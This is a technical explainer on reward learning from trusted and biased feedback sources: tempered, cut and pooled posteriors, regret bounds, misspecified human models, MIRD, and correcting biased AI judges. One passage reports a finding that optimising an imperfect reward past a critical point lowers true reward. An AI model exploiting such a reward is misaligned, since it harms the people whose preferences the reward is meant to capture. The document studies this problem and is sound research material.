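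Alice's meals illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the best-fitting reward predicts toast on 20% of days, which is her true rate, and a rival predicts 50%. The rival's probability divided by the best-fitting reward's is 2.5 on a toast day and 0.625 on a cake day. This ratio averages 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so at full power the average is no evidence against the rival. At η = 0.5 the ratios are replaced by their square roots, 1.58 and 0.79, which average 0.949. Over 365 independent meals, the product of these square roots averages 0.949³⁶⁵, or about 4 in a billion.

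This average is small for every rival far from the best fit, so it stays small when averaged over the prior, however many rivals there are. At full power the average is 1 for every rival, so the proof needs another way to rule out a chance fit by one of a vast number of candidates. When the model is misspecified, the argument also requires the average to stay below 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that it does if, for example, every mixture of two distributions in the model is also in the model.

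The weaker condition allows more priors, including heavy-tailed ones, although *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) warns that even the condition on the prior can be hard to check. A reward with a few features and an ordinary prior usually meets the stricter conditions, so the advantage matters mainly for very flexible reward models. The advantage also doesn't automatically carry over to a learner with two sources, because the theorem applies when the whole likelihood is raised to a power below 1. The learner keeps its trusted likelihood at full power, where the average ratio is again 1.

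Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, give an explicit bound. Let D_η be the Rényi divergence of order η between the model's predictions and the truth. Averaged over the posterior and over data sets,

D_η ≤ [η/(1 − η)] · KL_min + [(1 + η)/(1 − η)] · ε.

KL_min is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence that the model can achieve, and ε is a term that shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the prior. The KL_min term does not shrink, so the bound is useful only if the model can come close to the truth. The multiplier on ε is 3 at η = 0.5 and 19 at η = 0.9. It is smaller at low powers, but D_η is also a less demanding measure there. If we convert the bound to the divergence of order 0.5, the multiplier is 11 at η = 0.1 and 52 at η = 1/51. Alquier and Ridgway prove similar bounds for variational approximations,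 including Gaussian approximations in logistic regression, the form that the Bradley-Terry model takes.

For Alice's meals, KL_min is zero, so the theorem only confirms that a learner that sees only her meals will become sure that she prefers cake. Concentration guarantees concern how well the learner predicts the source, so they don't protect against a bias that the model can absorb into w.

In ordinary smooth models, the posterior also has a normal limit. Ray and colleagues report that *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves the pattern described earlier for a fixed power η, a bell curve centred as usual on the maximum-likelihood estimate but with 1/η times the usual variance. In their paper on generalized Bayesian inference, Frazier and Nott prove a normal limit for one module's parameters given the other's. This limit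 allows the uncertainty about θ to vary with w, which a single bell curve for both does not. A designer can fix separate weights for the trusted and suspect sources and their theorem still applies, because each weight can be absorbed into that source's loss.

### Powers that shrink as data accumulate

The best weight in the Gaussian example falls almost in proportion to 1/m, and so does the weight under coarsening. Theorems that assume a fixed power do not cover such weights, but Ray and colleagues extend them to powers that tend to zero and may depend on the data. For a single source of m observations, they find two thresholds.

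The first is 1/m. If η falls more slowly than this, the effective number of observations, ηm, keeps growing and the posterior still approaches a normal distribution. If η falls at the rate 1/m, the source never counts for more than a fixed number of observations, and the prior has a lasting influence. Ray and colleagues show that in some standard models the posterior then keeps the mathematical form of the prior instead of becoming normal.

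When η falls below the second threshold, 1/√m, the prior pulls the posterior mean noticeably away from the maximum-likelihood estimate. This pull is of order 1/(ηm), while sampling error is of order 1/√m. Suppose m = 10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prior has the weight of one observation, and its centre is one unit from the truth. The sampling error is then 0.01, and the pull is 0.001 at η = 0.1, 0.01 at η = 0.01 and 0.09 at η = 0.001. Between the two thresholds, the posterior has a normal shape, but its mean is too far from the maximum-likelihood estimate for that estimate's large-sample guarantees to apply.

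*Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) shows that when the power approaches 1, the condition on the prior is no longer enough and a condition on complexity is needed again.

### The threshold with a trusted source present

If the trusted data inform every component of w, neither lower threshold binds. The n trusted observations count in full, so the prior shifts the estimate by an amount of order 1/n at any η, well below the sampling error. A coarsened suspect source counts for at most α observations, so here it acts like extra prior information. As n grows, its influence fades and the learner's intervals approach those of the cut posterior.

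If the suspect source is biased, the danger is giving it too much weight. In the Gaussian model, a fixed offset moves the posterior mean by an amount of order ηm/n. For the intervals to keep correct coverage, this shift must be small compared with 1/√n, so ηm must grow more slowly than √n. The learner eventually finds the true reward under the weaker condition that ηm/n tends to zero. If the two sources are the same size, correct coverage requires η to fall faster than 1/√n. With a single source, η must instead fall more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to match the maximum-likelihood estimate.

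With 25 trusted and 50 suspect observations and an offset of 1, the 95% interval for w contains the true value 95% of the time at η = 1/51, 73% of the time at η = 0.1, and almost never at full weight. With 100 times as much data from each source, coverage at η = 1/51 falls to 3.5%. Recalculating the weight as η = 1/5001 restores coverage to 95%.

The single-source thresholds apply again wherever the trusted source provides no information. If only Alice's meals reveal how much she minds spending money and α is 12.5, the learner's estimate of her price weight never becomes more precise than the prior and 12.5 meals would allow.

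### Weights chosen from the data

A weight chosen from the data varies from one data set to another. Ray and colleagues' theorems cover such a weight if it stays proportionally close to some fixed sequence as data accumulate. Ray and colleagues also tested common selection rules in simulated linear regressions with 100 to 5,000 observations, where the wrong model left out a relevant variable.

| Selection rule | Chosen power, correct model | Chosen power, wrong model |
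|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out squared error | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out log score | Infinite in about half of data sets, otherwise falls like n^−0.63 | Falls like n^−1.04 |
| Squared error on a held-out 30% | Infinite in about half of data sets, otherwise falls like n^−0.61 to n^−0.63 | Much the same |

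An infinite power puts all the probability on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ray and colleagues prove that when a rule sometimes chooses an infinite power and otherwise a slowly falling one, the limit is a mixture of a point mass at that estimate and a normal distribution. The finite powers in these mixed cases lie between the two thresholds. When the model is wrong, the powers the log score chooses fall at about the rate of the first threshold, so the normal limit is not guaranteed. The pattern also depends on the data, since the same log score chose an infinite power under every model they tried in samples of US wage data.

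With two sources, the weight can fail even to settle down, which Ray and colleagues' theorems require. This happens with Lin and colleagues' trial-based score when the bias shrinks at least as fast as the sampling error, so the theorems may not apply in the range where partial influence could help most.

Frazier and Nott's pooled weight does not converge to a fixed value in this range either, but their theorem averages over its variation. The theorem therefore applies to a weight chosen from the data, though it guarantees only the accuracy of the estimate. They note that the random weight makes it hard to determine the shape of the pooled posterior or the coverage of its credible regions.

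A designer who needs both an accurate estimate and a valid interval can report them separately. The cut posterior's interval for w depends only on the trusted data, so choosing η or ω does not affect its coverage. The learner can use the tempered or pooled estimate as its best guess and the cut posterior's interval to judge how wrong that guess might be.

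## From a reward posterior to a policy

The guarantees for cut, semi-modular and tempered posteriors concern the reward parameter w, or predictions of new feedback. But an agent uses w to choose actions, often among options the person was never asked about. The relevant measure is therefore regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward, and a guarantee about w does not always give a guarantee about regret.

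### How an error in the reward becomes regret

If the reward is linear and the agent can't ask further questions, only the posterior mean ŵ affects its choice, because the expected reward of an option with features f is ŵ · f. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same action, however different their widths.

Let f̂ be the features of the best option under ŵ and f* those of the best option under the true w. Since ŵ · f̂ is at least as large as ŵ · f*,

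regret = w · (f* − f̂) ≤ (w − ŵ) · (f* − f̂).

Regret is therefore at most the length of the error in w multiplied by the distance between the two options. An accurate estimate guarantees low regret only if the options are not too far apart.

In the flight example, if Alice's true weights are (−1, −9), the learner books the right flight as long as it values an hour at more than $3. An estimate of (−1, −3.1) therefore loses her no reward, even though it is off by 5.9. But if her true weights are (−1, −3.1), an estimate of (−1, −2.9) makes the learner book the wrong flight, even though it is off by only 0.2. She loses only 0.1 in reward because the two flights are similar. If the differences between the flights were 1,000 times larger, the same error would lose her 100.

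An agent that searches many options tends to find ones where the learned reward and the true reward differ a lot. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers the true reward.

### Two features and one trusted source

The Gaussian example extends to two reward weights, w₁ and w₂, each with a standard normal prior. All 25 trusted comparisons are between options that differ only in feature 1, so they give w₁ a precision of 6.25 and provide no information about w₂. The suspect source provides 50 observations of each weight, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Its observations overstate w₁ by 1 on average but are unbiased for w₂.

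The best weight for feature 1 is still 1/51. If the designer applies that weight to the whole source, the posterior variance of w₂ is 1/(1 + 50/51), or 0.50. Full weight would give 0.02, and a cut leaves the variance at its prior value of 1.

To see the effect on behaviour, suppose both true weights are 1 and every average equals its expected value. The agent can choose any pair of feature values whose length is at most 1.

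| Weight on the suspect source | Estimate of w₁ | Estimate of w₂ | Variance of w₂ | Squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0.86 | 0 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.414 |
| 1/51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.074 |
| 1 (full) | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.063 |
| 1/51 on feature 1, 1 on feature 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Full weight has almost three times the squared error of the single weight, but slightly lower regret. This choice depends only on the ratio of the two reward weights, and both treatments make feature 1 look about twice as important as feature 2. Full weight does this by nearly doubling the estimate for feature 1, and the single weight does it by halving the estimate for feature 2.

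The cut does worst because its estimate of w₂ is zero, so the agent ignores feature 2. It would accept an option that gains 0.1 on feature 1 and loses 5 on feature 2, a true loss of 4.9. With a likelihood weight of 1/51, the agent would refuse this option.

Separate weights for the two features solve the problem in this example, and they are easy to apply because the suspect likelihood is a product of one factor for each feature. A real comparison often involves both features, so the designer has to sort comparisons into modules or give each feature its own rationality coefficient. The source's errors on the two features are also independent in the example. If they had a correlation of −0.5, a learner that learned w₁ correctly from the trusted data would treat the source's offset on feature 1 as noise and therefore raise its estimate of w₂ by up to 0.5.

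### A bias that no trusted answer can reveal

Now suppose the suspect source also overstates w₂ by 1. If the learner gives that source full weight on feature 2, its estimate of w₂ is 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.69 to 2.24, while the true value is 1. The trusted comparisons have the same probability whatever w₂ is, so neither a test for conflict nor a score on held-out trusted answers can detect the error. More suspect data would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

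Full weight on feature 2 was right in the table only because the example assumed the source was undistorted there. A designer who expects a typical offset of 1 on feature 2 should give the source's average a variance of 1.02, or a precision of 0.98, which is exactly what the single weight of 1/51 gives. A scalar weight is therefore sensible if the source is as likely to be wrong about feature 2 as about feature 1. Separate weights for each direction are better if the designer has a reason from outside the data to think the distortion is confined to feature 1, as when temptation affects Alice's taste for sugar but not her attitude to price.

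Without such a reason, it's worth asking the trusted source a few questions about feature 2. Each answer adds 0.25 to the precision, so four answers add as much as the 50 suspect observations do at a weight of 1/51.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit the feedback equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. This ambiguity can cause regret only if the agent uses the reward to choose between options that differ along a direction the feedback doesn't identify.

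### Small errors in the model of a person

A designer rarely knows the offset in w, but can more easily judge how far a model's predictions are from a person's behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how large a reward error can result from a given error in the human model. Their learner picks the reward that gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. They measure the model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

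Hong and colleagues prove that a model of a person can be nearly right and still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any data set and any tolerance, they construct a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every reward. The squared error between this person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible value. The person departs from the model only in tiny windows around the actions in the data. In their illustration, the departure is a factor of a billion, but the windows can be so narrow that the divergence stays small. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

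They also prove a bound under two assumptions. The data must single out one best reward, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, as a function of the reward parameters, by at least some c > 0 in every direction. This second condition is called strong log-concavity. On average over data sets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits under the true reward.

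In the example of Alice's meals, if toast is truly one unit better than cake, the model predicts that she eats toast on 73% of days. She eats it on 20%, which gives a divergence of 0.61. The curvature is at least 0.16 between the true gap of 1 and the fitted gap of −1.39, so the squared error is at most 7.7. The actual squared error is 5.7, so the bound holds, but it is too loose to rule out a reward that favours cake. The divergence would have to be below about 0.1 to guarantee that the learner prefers toast.

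With two or more features, no single comparison satisfies the curvature condition either, because its likelihood curves only along the difference between its two options. An average over varied comparisons can curve in every direction, which is probably enough for a similar bound. In the two-feature example, though, the likelihood of the trusted data has no curvature along feature 2, so the bound is infinite.

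Hong and colleagues tested the bound in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, misjudged how the environment responds to actions, or were still learning the task. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then moved the learner's model of the demonstrator step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. In every experiment, a better model of the demonstrator gave a more accurate reward, and they saw no sign of the worst case.

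The evidence is encouraging but narrow. Each experiment inferred a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so unidentified directions could not cause problems. Hong and colleagues also do not give a bound on regret. They point out that there can always be an environment where a small difference between two rewards has large consequences.

### Which errors each model tolerates

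An inaccurate reward can still lead to the right behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the model of a person are harmless in this sense, assuming unlimited demonstrations. It compares the Boltzmann model with the optimality model, in which the person always acts optimally, and the maximum causal entropy model, in which the person balances reward against keeping their behaviour random.

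| Model of the person | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely ones | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model isn't robust to temptation, because temptation makes Alice choose the worse dish more often than the better one. It is robust to a wrong β only when there is a single source. With two sources, a wrong ratio between their coefficients distorts the trade-offs between features. Tempering doesn't add any entries to the table either, because with a single source and unlimited data, any fixed power leads to the same reward.

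None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount rate γ, which sets how much a person values later rewards. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't affect behaviour, because the additions cancel along a whole path, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. But if the person's rate is γ₁ and the learner assumes γ₂, an amount (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) is left over at each step. However close the two rates are, a large enough Φ makes this remainder outweigh the rest of the reward.

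In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of such errors. They remove the parts of each reward that never affect behaviour, rescale the remainder to length one, and take half the distance between the two rescaled rewards. This measure is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a value of about 0.5 or more, and arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can produce values close to 1.

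The maximum distance in the last result can correspond to a very small loss. Suppose toast is better than cake by 0.01 units, so that Alice picks it 50.25% of the time at β = 1. If cake were better by 0.01, she would pick toast 49.75% of the time. This shift of half a percentage point reverses the ranking and gives the maximum distance, but choosing the wrong dish loses only 0.01 units. The squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, is 0.0004. Skalse and Abate object to that measure because it can be tiny when two rewards have opposite rankings. Their measure suits an agent that may find options where a small difference is magnified, but it is too strict for one that only chooses between these two dishes.

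The result about discount rates also depends on rewards with a very large Φ. A designer can exclude many of these by using a few features and a prior that favours modest weights. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards can remove some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains among them. Hong and colleagues prove a bound for short-sighted people that grows in proportion to the error in the discount rate, but they assume the data identify a single reward.

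### Questions that the learner chooses

Most theorems on cut and pooled posteriors assume independent observations from a fixed distribution. A learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers breaks that assumption. Bayes' rule is still valid if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong, the choice of questions affects which reward the learner converges to.

Suppose a person follows the noisy-choice model with a true weight of 1 on some feature, but answers at random 10% of the time. A learner that asks only about options differing by one unit of the feature converges to a weight of 0.89, while one that asks only about options differing by four units converges to 0.66. The pseudo-true value therefore depends on which questions the learner asks. This applies to the trusted source too, so even the cut posterior can shift as the questions change if the trusted model is slightly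 wrong.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, bound the resulting prediction error. One factor in their bound is the largest ratio of how often a kind of case occurs in use to how often it occurred in training. If half of an agent's decisions involve price but only 5% of its questions did, this factor is at least 10. The bound applies to the best-fitting model from a finite set, not to a posterior. They also find that the error no amount of data can remove and the error from having too little data can add up or partly cancel. Their method is designed to choose questions that are informative, resemble later use and make these errors cancel. It predicted best in all three of their experiments with misspecified models. In two of these, its questions were the least representative of any method's, so resemblance to later use can't fully explain its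 accuracy.

Tempering alone gives no rule for choosing questions. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) address this by averaging the tempered likelihood of each possible answer over the current belief, then rescaling the averages to add up to one. The learner uses these values as weights when it calculates how much it would gain from a question.

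If two equally probable rewards predict answer A with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, the question's expected information gain is 0.33 nats at full weight and 0.11 nats at η = 0.5. The learner would therefore ask the trusted source instead if that source could answer, at the same cost, a question that is equally informative at full weight.

In one test by Barlas and colleagues, the learner asked a simulated agent to choose one basket of goods from each of ten pairs. Raising the likelihood to a power of 0.6 gave low error whether or not the assumed noise was right. In a test on drug concentrations with a wrong model, predictions at a power of 0.2 got worse as data accumulated, and higher powers did better. They note that very few rules exist for choosing the power when the learner starts with no data.

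Some learners choose actions rather than questions and learn from the results. Thompson sampling, a common method, draws one reward from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that reward. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) and *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) bound the regret of Thompson sampling when the posterior is tempered. But *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of Thompson sampling when the model is wrong as "poorly understood".

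A wrong prior alone can cause lasting regret. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe actions succeed half the time, and some risky ones may succeed three quarters of the time. If the prior makes good risky actions look extremely rare, the agent almost never tries one, so it never collects the data that would correct the prior. Its average regret per period then does not shrink to zero.

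### Neural reward models

The theorems about normal limits and valid intervals assume that one parameter value fits best, that the log-likelihood curves downwards around it in every direction, and that observations greatly outnumber parameters. Neural reward models usually violate all three assumptions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a single layer of ten units has over 3.6 million equivalent settings. The posterior therefore has many peaks, and a bell curve around one of them describes little of it. It also can't be strongly log-concave, because a strictly concave function has only one maximum.

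Results about predictions, such as the concentration theorem for power posteriors, are more robust because equivalent settings make the same predictions. But they don't rule out a source's bias affecting the learned reward.

Unidentified directions are also harder to find in a network. With two features, the designer can see that no trusted comparison varies feature 2. A network has no list of features to check, and its rewards for unfamiliar options depend on its architecture and training as well as on the feedback. The designer can still set different weights for different types of comparison, but not for directions of w.

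A reward model may also work well only for the agent trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan et al.) demonstrates failures when a reward model is reused to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent may try options that the earlier one never did, so a designer should test a reward model, and the weight η used to learn it, by training new agents on it.

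### Regret with several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, which applies directly to behaviour. It studies an agent that acts in K episodes. After each episode, M sources compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory with some probability that depends on the true reward. Each source may deviate from that probability, but its absolute deviations over all K episodes sum to at most ω.

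Regret here is the total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent's trajectory. It can't exceed K. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a case in which expected regret is at least about

max(√(K/M), ω),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term is the loss from noise, which more sources can average out. The second comes from a case with two actions, where the ideal judge prefers one slightly more often. That action's advantage is only ω/K, so every source can answer at random without exceeding its budget, which hides the difference. The agent can only guess, so it picks the worse action in half the episodes and loses about ω/2.

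Treating the sources as exact can be much worse. Shi and colleagues consider an agent that pools all the answers, allows only for random noise, and acts on the most optimistic reward that still seems plausible. In the worst case, its regret is about ω√K, capped at K. The deviations shift its estimate, so its range of plausible rewards can exclude the true one. Adding sources does not help if they all deviate in the same way.

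With K = 10,000 and M = 4, noise contributes about 50. If each source deviates by 5 percentage points on average, ω is 500. The lower bound is then about 500, while ω√K is 50,000, so the naive agent can do badly in most episodes.

Their own algorithm gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Find how much the rewards that are still plausible disagree about the comparison.
2. Divide the square of that disagreement by a measure of how much they disagree about earlier comparisons, plus a constant.
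3. If the result, Υ, is at most 1, use a weight of 1. Otherwise use 1/√Υ.

A comparison unlike any earlier one can have a large Υ, and at Υ = 4 it gets half weight. A deviation does the most harm on such a comparison, because few other answers constrain the fit. The weight resembles a power η, but it is set per comparison rather than per source. All M sources get the same weight on a given comparison, so the algorithm does not identify a less reliable source.

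When the agent knows how its actions affect the environment and the reward is linear, its regret is at most about (√(K/M) + ω) times the number of features. If it has to learn those effects, the bound gains a term that grows like √K and does not shrink with more sources, since they all judge the same trajectory. Shi and colleagues also cover more general reward models, which could include neural networks. For these, they replace the number of features with measures of how varied the possible rewards are and how long new comparisons can keep differing from the learner's predictions. For a large network, these measures may be too large for the bound to be useful.

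A steady bias like Alice's uses up the budget quickly. If the true probability of choosing toast is 73% and she chooses it 20% of the time, every comparison adds 0.53 to ω. The bound then grows in proportion to K, and the agent may never improve.

We can also use these rates to compare pooling with a cut. Suppose one of the four sources is exact. Ignoring constants, an agent that uses only that source has regret of about √10,000 = 100. Using all four gives about 50 + ω, which is lower only if ω is below 50, meaning an average deviation of less than half a percentage point. The algorithm can't make this choice because it has no way to mark a source as trusted.

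A posterior guarantee describes the learner's posterior over w once it has enough data, and sometimes how often its intervals contain the true value. Shi and colleagues' result instead limits the total reward the agent loses through mistakes while it learns, for every pattern of deviations within the budget. It provides no posterior or interval for w. The designer still has to judge the suspect sources well enough to set an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true value is higher.

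## Correcting the source or widening the belief instead of discounting

Tempering and cutting both limit how far an untrusted source can shift the learned reward. A designer can instead give the learner a belief wide enough to cover both sources' answers, use trusted labels to estimate the untrusted source's bias and subtract it, or replace the log-likelihood with a loss that discounts only implausible observations. Each option assumes something different about what is wrong with the source.

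### A belief that covers both answers

If two likelihoods are close to bell curves, tempering one of them still leaves a posterior with a single bell curve. In the earlier example, the trusted likelihood peaks at −2 and the suspect one at +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. At η = 0.25, the posterior is centred on −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The learner settles on a value that matches neither source's estimate, and it gives almost no probability to the suspect source's estimate, which is seven standard deviations away.

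Krasheninnikov and colleagues developed a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) that keeps both possibilities open. It starts from two finished reward functions, one from each source, and doesn't need to know which source is suspect. It assumes that each reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour for some task in the environment where the designer tested it. MIRD then mixes the two behaviours instead of averaging the reward weights. Each draw from its belief has four steps:

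1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that follows the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent that follows the second.
3. Treat the whole set as demonstrations by one person, and find the reward that best explains it under the maximum causal entropy model.
4. Keep that reward, and start again with a new b.

An agent that follows the reward found in the third step matches the average features of the demonstrations, so its features are a mixture of those that the two input rewards lead to. Since the true reward is linear in the features, the agent's true reward is the same mixture of what it would earn by following each input, and can't be lower than the worse of the two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove this for agents with the same level of randomness as the model in the third step. By the same argument,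 the agent can't do better than it would by following the better input.

Suppose the five-hour flight for $2 in the flight example is the only one with a stopover. Alice hates stopovers, but neither inferred reward takes them into account. A learner that averages the two rewards books that flight, which could suit her less than both the cheapest flight and the fastest. MIRD's simulated agents almost never book it, so an agent that follows one of MIRD's rewards almost never does either. But if there is no stopover and Alice's true weights are (−5, −5), the five-hour flight is the best, with a reward of −35. The cheapest and the fastest are both worth −50, so an agent that follows any reward MIRD draws earns about −50.

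The guarantee applies only in the environment that MIRD simulates. With β = 1 and an equal mixture of the two behaviours, half the simulated bookings are for the cheapest flight and half for the fastest. Of the four flights, these two have the highest total of dollars plus hours, so the reward that best explains the bookings gives about +2.3 for every dollar and every hour. An agent using this reward on a new list of flights would look for slow, expensive ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a belief meant for a new environment needs to contain the true reward, not just a reward that produces the right behaviour in the old one.

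### Four requirements and a test in a kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties that a combined belief should have:

1. It covers every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other. This is useful if errors affect each feature separately.
2. It covers all the trade-offs between the two inputs, such as the flights of intermediate price and length.
3. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, so do the rewards in the belief. A stronger version applies this to each feature separately.
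4. It gives the two inputs' behaviours about the same probability.

The first two properties protect against errors in the inputs, and the third makes the belief specific enough to act on. MIRD has the fourth property and the strong version of the third. It lacks the first, and also the second when the inputs conflict on more than one feature. A variant called MIRD-IF, which simulates agents for every combination of weights described in the first property, has the first, second and fourth properties but only a weak version of the third. The method closest to tempering treats each input reward as the true one plus Gaussian noise and applies Bayes' rule, so a designer can discount an input by assuming more noise. This method has only the first two properties.

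They compared the methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can make flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. The agent pursues reward but receives a penalty for any action that makes it less able to pursue the other rewards in its belief.

In one test, the first input gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which could still become cake or toast. With MIRD-IF or the Gaussian method, it left the flour alone, because under those methods the true reward might value only pasta. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the inputs' errors affect each feature separately.

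In another test, both inputs favoured cake, with weights of 0.1 and 1. Every method except the Gaussian one led the agent to bake. The Gaussian belief about the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it left a 22% chance that cake was bad. Its width depends only on the assumed noise, so it is the same whether the inputs agree or conflict.

The last test gave toast a reward of 1 in one input and cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. The desired behaviour was to make dough and stop. When the agent added the two rewards, it always made toast. It made toast least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF, but sometimes did nothing because the inferred reward could penalise dough.

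Widening the belief is the best choice when nobody knows which source to trust, mistakes are hard to undo, and the agent can wait or ask. If the agent must act at once, only the average reward matters, so the extra width doesn't help. MIRD also doesn't account for how much evidence lies behind each input, even if one rests on ten times as much data as another. Each draw requires a full round of reward inference, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could be too slow in realistic environments.

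### Subtracting the bias

If the trusted source has judged some of the same cases as the suspect one, the learner can estimate the suspect source's bias and remove it. Suppose both sources answer n shared cases, and the suspect source also answers m others. Let zᵢ and yᵢ be the trusted and suspect answers on shared case i, and let ȳ be the suspect average over the other cases. A corrected estimate of w is

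ŵ = λȳ + (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − λyᵢ),

where λ sets how much the estimate relies on the suspect source. If the suspect answers average w + d, the first term averages λ(w + d) and the second averages w − λ(w + d). The offset d cancels, whatever its size and whatever the value of λ.

A corrected source remains useful at large m because more suspect answers reduce the noise in ȳ, and no bias remains to dominate the estimate. Tempering leaves the offset in the data, so η has to fall as m grows, and the source never contributes more precision than 1/d².

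To compare the two, we can reuse the earlier Gaussian example, with 25 trusted answers of variance 4 and suspect answers offset by 1, but now the suspect answers also have a variance of 4. In each source, real differences between cases contribute 3 to the variance and the source's own noise contributes 1, so the two answers to a shared case have a correlation ρ of 0.75. The trusted answers alone give a mean squared error of 0.160.

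| Suspect answers on other cases | Best tempering | Correction with λ = 1 | Correction with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 0.138 | 0.088 | 0.074 |
| 5,000 | 0.138 | 0.081 | 0.070 |

When the two sources' answers have the same variance, the best λ is ρ/(1 + n/m). With unlimited suspect answers, the error falls to (1 − ρ²) times the error from the trusted answers alone. In this example, the 25 trusted answers then give the same error as about 57 would alone, and only more trusted answers can reduce it further.

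Whether correction beats tempering depends on the offset d, the correlation ρ, and the squared error A from the trusted answers alone. With many suspect answers, correction has the lower error if ρ² is greater than A/(A + d²). At an offset of 1, a correlation above 0.37 is enough. At an offset of 0.1, it must exceed 0.97, so a designer who knows the bias is small should temper.

Correcting the source improves on a cut only if both sources answer some of the same cases. If they answer separate cases, the best estimate of the offset is the suspect average minus the trusted average. Subtracting that from the suspect average leaves the trusted average, which a cut would also give. The shared cases must also resemble the others. If Alice states her preferences only at lunch but gives in to temptation mostly at dinner, the correction will be too small. If her statements are wrong, the correction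 will carry their error over to her meals.

### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Developers of language models often replace human comparisons with cheaper ones from another model, called an AI judge. These judges can have steady biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct such biases within direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their version, DB-DPO, works as follows:

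1. Compute the average training loss on the N comparisons that only the AI judge has labelled.
2. Have the AI judge label the n human-labelled comparisons as well.
3. On those n comparisons, compute the loss with the AI labels minus the loss with the human labels. Give more weight to the kinds of response that are more common in the AI-labelled data.
4. Subtract the average difference from the loss in the first step, and train on the result.

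Because the correction applies to the whole loss, it can remove different amounts of bias from different features. A single power can't do this.

Xia and colleagues bound how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best available model. One term in the bound shrinks as N grows. Another depends on ν/n, where ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree and n is the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement has the same effect on that term as doubling n. A third term accounts for errors in the weights from the third step. The bound assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both data sets use the same kinds of prompt, and that the human-labelled responses cover everything in the AI-labelled data.

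They tested DB-DPO with deliberately biased judges that agreed with the trusted labels 63% to 67% of the time. The trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a fixed alternative.

| Task | Judge's bias | Mixed labels, uncorrected | DB-DPO | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Favours the first response | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
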